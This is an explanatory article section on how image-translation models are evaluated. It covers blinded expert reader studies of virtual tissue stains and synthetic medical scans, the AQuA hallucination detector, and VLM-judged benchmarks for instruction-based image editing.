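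In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists judged 30 virtual stains without knowing their origin. They marked 18 as chemical, one as virtual and 11 as uncertain, and gave almost the same answers for real stains. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, radiologists also had trouble telling translated MRI scans from real ones. They labelled only 19.3 per cent of the synthetic scans as synthetic, and mislabelled 16.7 per cent of the real ones as synthetic.

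Quality ratings have a similar limit. In *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, five pathologists rated 18 virtual stains and their real counterparts on details such as the nuclei, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Eighteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. More importantly, a well-stained nucleus gets a high rating even if the patient has no cell there.

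*H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer* explains why this matters more for tissue than for ordinary pictures. The colour of an apple in a fruit basket is unimportant as long as it looks like an apple, but in a tissue sample "it matters if a specific cell is stained or not". Unpaired training doesn't guarantee that the right cells are stained. According to *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026), such methods may produce a realistic stain but put a disease marker in the wrong place.

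In *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts would notice flawed virtual stains. They generated stains of kidney tissue with well-trained models and with poor models, whose training they had deliberately stopped early. Three pathologists rated the images without seeing the real stains and reached a consensus on 127, of which 61 came from the poor models. The pathologists accepted nearly all the images from the good models, but also some from the poor ones. Two of the accepted images lacked several nuclei that the real stain showed.

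A picture of kidney tissue with fewer nuclei still looks plausible, and the pathologists had nothing to compare it with, so they were not careless.

Huang and colleagues also built a program, AQuA, that detects bad virtual stains without the true image. It converts the virtual stain back into an image of the undyed tissue, stains it again, and repeats this several times, so that small errors accumulate. A classifier then uses the whole series to classify the stain as good or bad. AQuA correctly sorted 99.8 per cent of about 2,100 kidney images by whether a good or a poor model had made them.

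That is impressive, but each image's label depended on the model that produced it rather than on the image itself, so AQuA may partly have learned to recognise the style of undertrained models. However, it also rejected images from models that had instead memorised a training set that was too small. It did accept one lung image, consisting almost entirely of red blood cells, that the pathologists rejected. Such images were rare in its training data.

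### Comparing outputs with the true image

The most informative tests of medical translation models give experts a task and compare their answers with the truth. Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026) did this for mammograms in *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*. Doctors can make breast tumours easier to see by injecting a dye that contains iodine, but some patients can't safely have it. The researchers trained a CycleGAN on pairs of images from 100 patients to predict the dye-enhanced image from an ordinary one.

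Three radiologists then looked for lesions in images of 63 breasts from 40 other patients; 37 of the breasts had a lesion. They saw the real and synthetic images in separate sessions at least two weeks apart.

| | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found (sensitivity) | 87.4% | 72.1% |
| Healthy breasts correctly cleared (specificity) | 92.3% | 90.0% |

The radiologists reported no invented structures, and specificity barely fell, so the system did not seem to add lesions that misled them. But they missed more lesions on the synthetic images: out of 111 chances to find one, the three radiologists together succeeded 97 times on the real images and 80 times on the synthetic ones. When the researchers later compared the images side by side, they found that the missed lesions were present in the synthetic versions but fainter.

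Standard similarity measures did little to reveal this. The researchers measured how much each real and each synthetic image differed from the ordinary mammogram. When they used mean absolute error, the two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.99. Most of a mammogram is healthy tissue, so a slightly faint lesion hardly affects an average over all pixels. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) likewise considers SSIM and peak signal-to-noise ratio not robust enough for virtual stains, and uses blind evaluation by an expert instead.

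The synthetic mammograms also lacked a halo that appeared at the edge of more than half of the real ones. Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues count this as an improvement because the halo is a known flaw of the imaging process, but its absence is an error under strict comparison with the real image. So even with perfect pairs, someone has to decide which properties the output should keep.

The system learned from pairs, so the results don't show how well unpaired training would work. The test was also small and came from one hospital. But it separates errors that a realism test mixes together, because an invented lesion lowers specificity and a lost one lowers sensitivity.

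*Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation* reports that synthetic brain scans looked right at first, but closer comparison with the real ones revealed subtle changes within tumours. The overall impression was that the tumours' grades would have stayed the same, although some of the changes could affect clinical assessment.

### Editing pictures on request

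People now mostly transform pictures by giving a general image editor a written request, such as "turn the horse into a zebra". The user states what should change and implies that the rest of the picture should stay the same. Recent benchmarks therefore give separate scores for making the change and for preserving the rest, usually with a vision-language model as the judge.

VIEScore asks the judge for marks out of 10. For an edit, one mark is for making the requested change and another for leaving the rest alone. Two more are for looking natural and for being free of visible defects. The overall score is

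$$\sqrt{\min(\text{change},\ \text{preservation})\times\min(\text{naturalness},\ \text{freedom from defects})}$$

Suppose an editing model turns a horse into an excellent zebra but also replaces the meadow. It gets 9 for the change, 4 for preservation, 9 for naturalness and 8 for freedom from defects, so its overall score is √(4 × 8), or about 5.7. A model that returns the horse untouched gets 0 for the change and therefore 0 overall, even if it preserved the picture perfectly. CycleGAN's barely altered dogs would rightly get low scores too.

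In 2025, the paper "Step1X-Edit" used this scheme for GEdit-Bench, a set of 606 requests based on those of real users. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4o led with about 7.5 out of 10 on the English requests, and the paper's own editor, also called Step1X-Edit, scored about 6.7. In the ImgEdit benchmark, also from 2025, the judge gives marks from 1 to 5 for following the instruction, the quality of the edit and preserving details. The last two marks may not exceed the first, which again stops an editor from scoring well by leaving the image unchanged.

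GIE-Bench, which Yusu Qian and colleagues at Apple published in the same year, separates the two parts more fully. A model answers multiple-choice questions about the edited picture to check whether the requested change was made. A program checks preservation by masking the object that was supposed to change and comparing the rest with the original. On more than 1,000 edits, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 followed instructions best but often altered parts of the picture it should have left alone, a weakness that a single score could have hidden. OpenAI has since released several newer image models, so the result may not apply to its current ones.

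These judges agree with people only moderately. Ku and colleagues found that VIEScore matched human ratings less well on edits than on pictures generated from scratch. Edits are harder to judge because the judge has to compare two pictures and notice small differences anywhere in them. ImgEdit trained its own judge, which agreed with people in nearly 70 per cent of cases.

A mask makes that comparison exact but can mark the wrong parts of the image to be kept. If the request is to remove a horse, its shadow and its reflection in a pond should go too. A program that masks only the horse will give an editor that removes all three a lower score than one that leaves the shadow.
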